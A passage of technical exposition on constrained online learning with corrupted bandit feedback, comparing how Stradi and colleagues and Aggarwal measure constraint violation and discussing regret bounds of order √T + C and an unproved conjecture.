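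If the learner receives full feedback on the constraints but bandit feedback on the losses, both bounds stay at √T + C, so the problem comes from bandit feedback on the constraints. A learner that knows C can also achieve √T + C with bandit feedback on both losses and constraints, by widening its confidence intervals to allow for the corruption.

Stradi and colleagues can obtain hard violation of order √T from noisy readings when C is zero because they measure violation differently from Aggarwal. They take the positive part of the *mean* constraint value at the learner's randomised choice. By that measure, the action 0.5 in world B causes no violation, since the shifts average to zero. They also assume that some choice has positive slack in every round. But their benchmark is more demanding than Aggarwal's, because it has to satisfy the mean constraints only in total over the whole game.

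It is not known whether bandit feedback forces higher regret than full feedback. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that for C of order √T there are two problems such that any algorithm with violation of order √T in one must have regret of at least order T^(½+α) in the other, for some positive constant α. They have not proved this, so a better algorithm might still close the gap.
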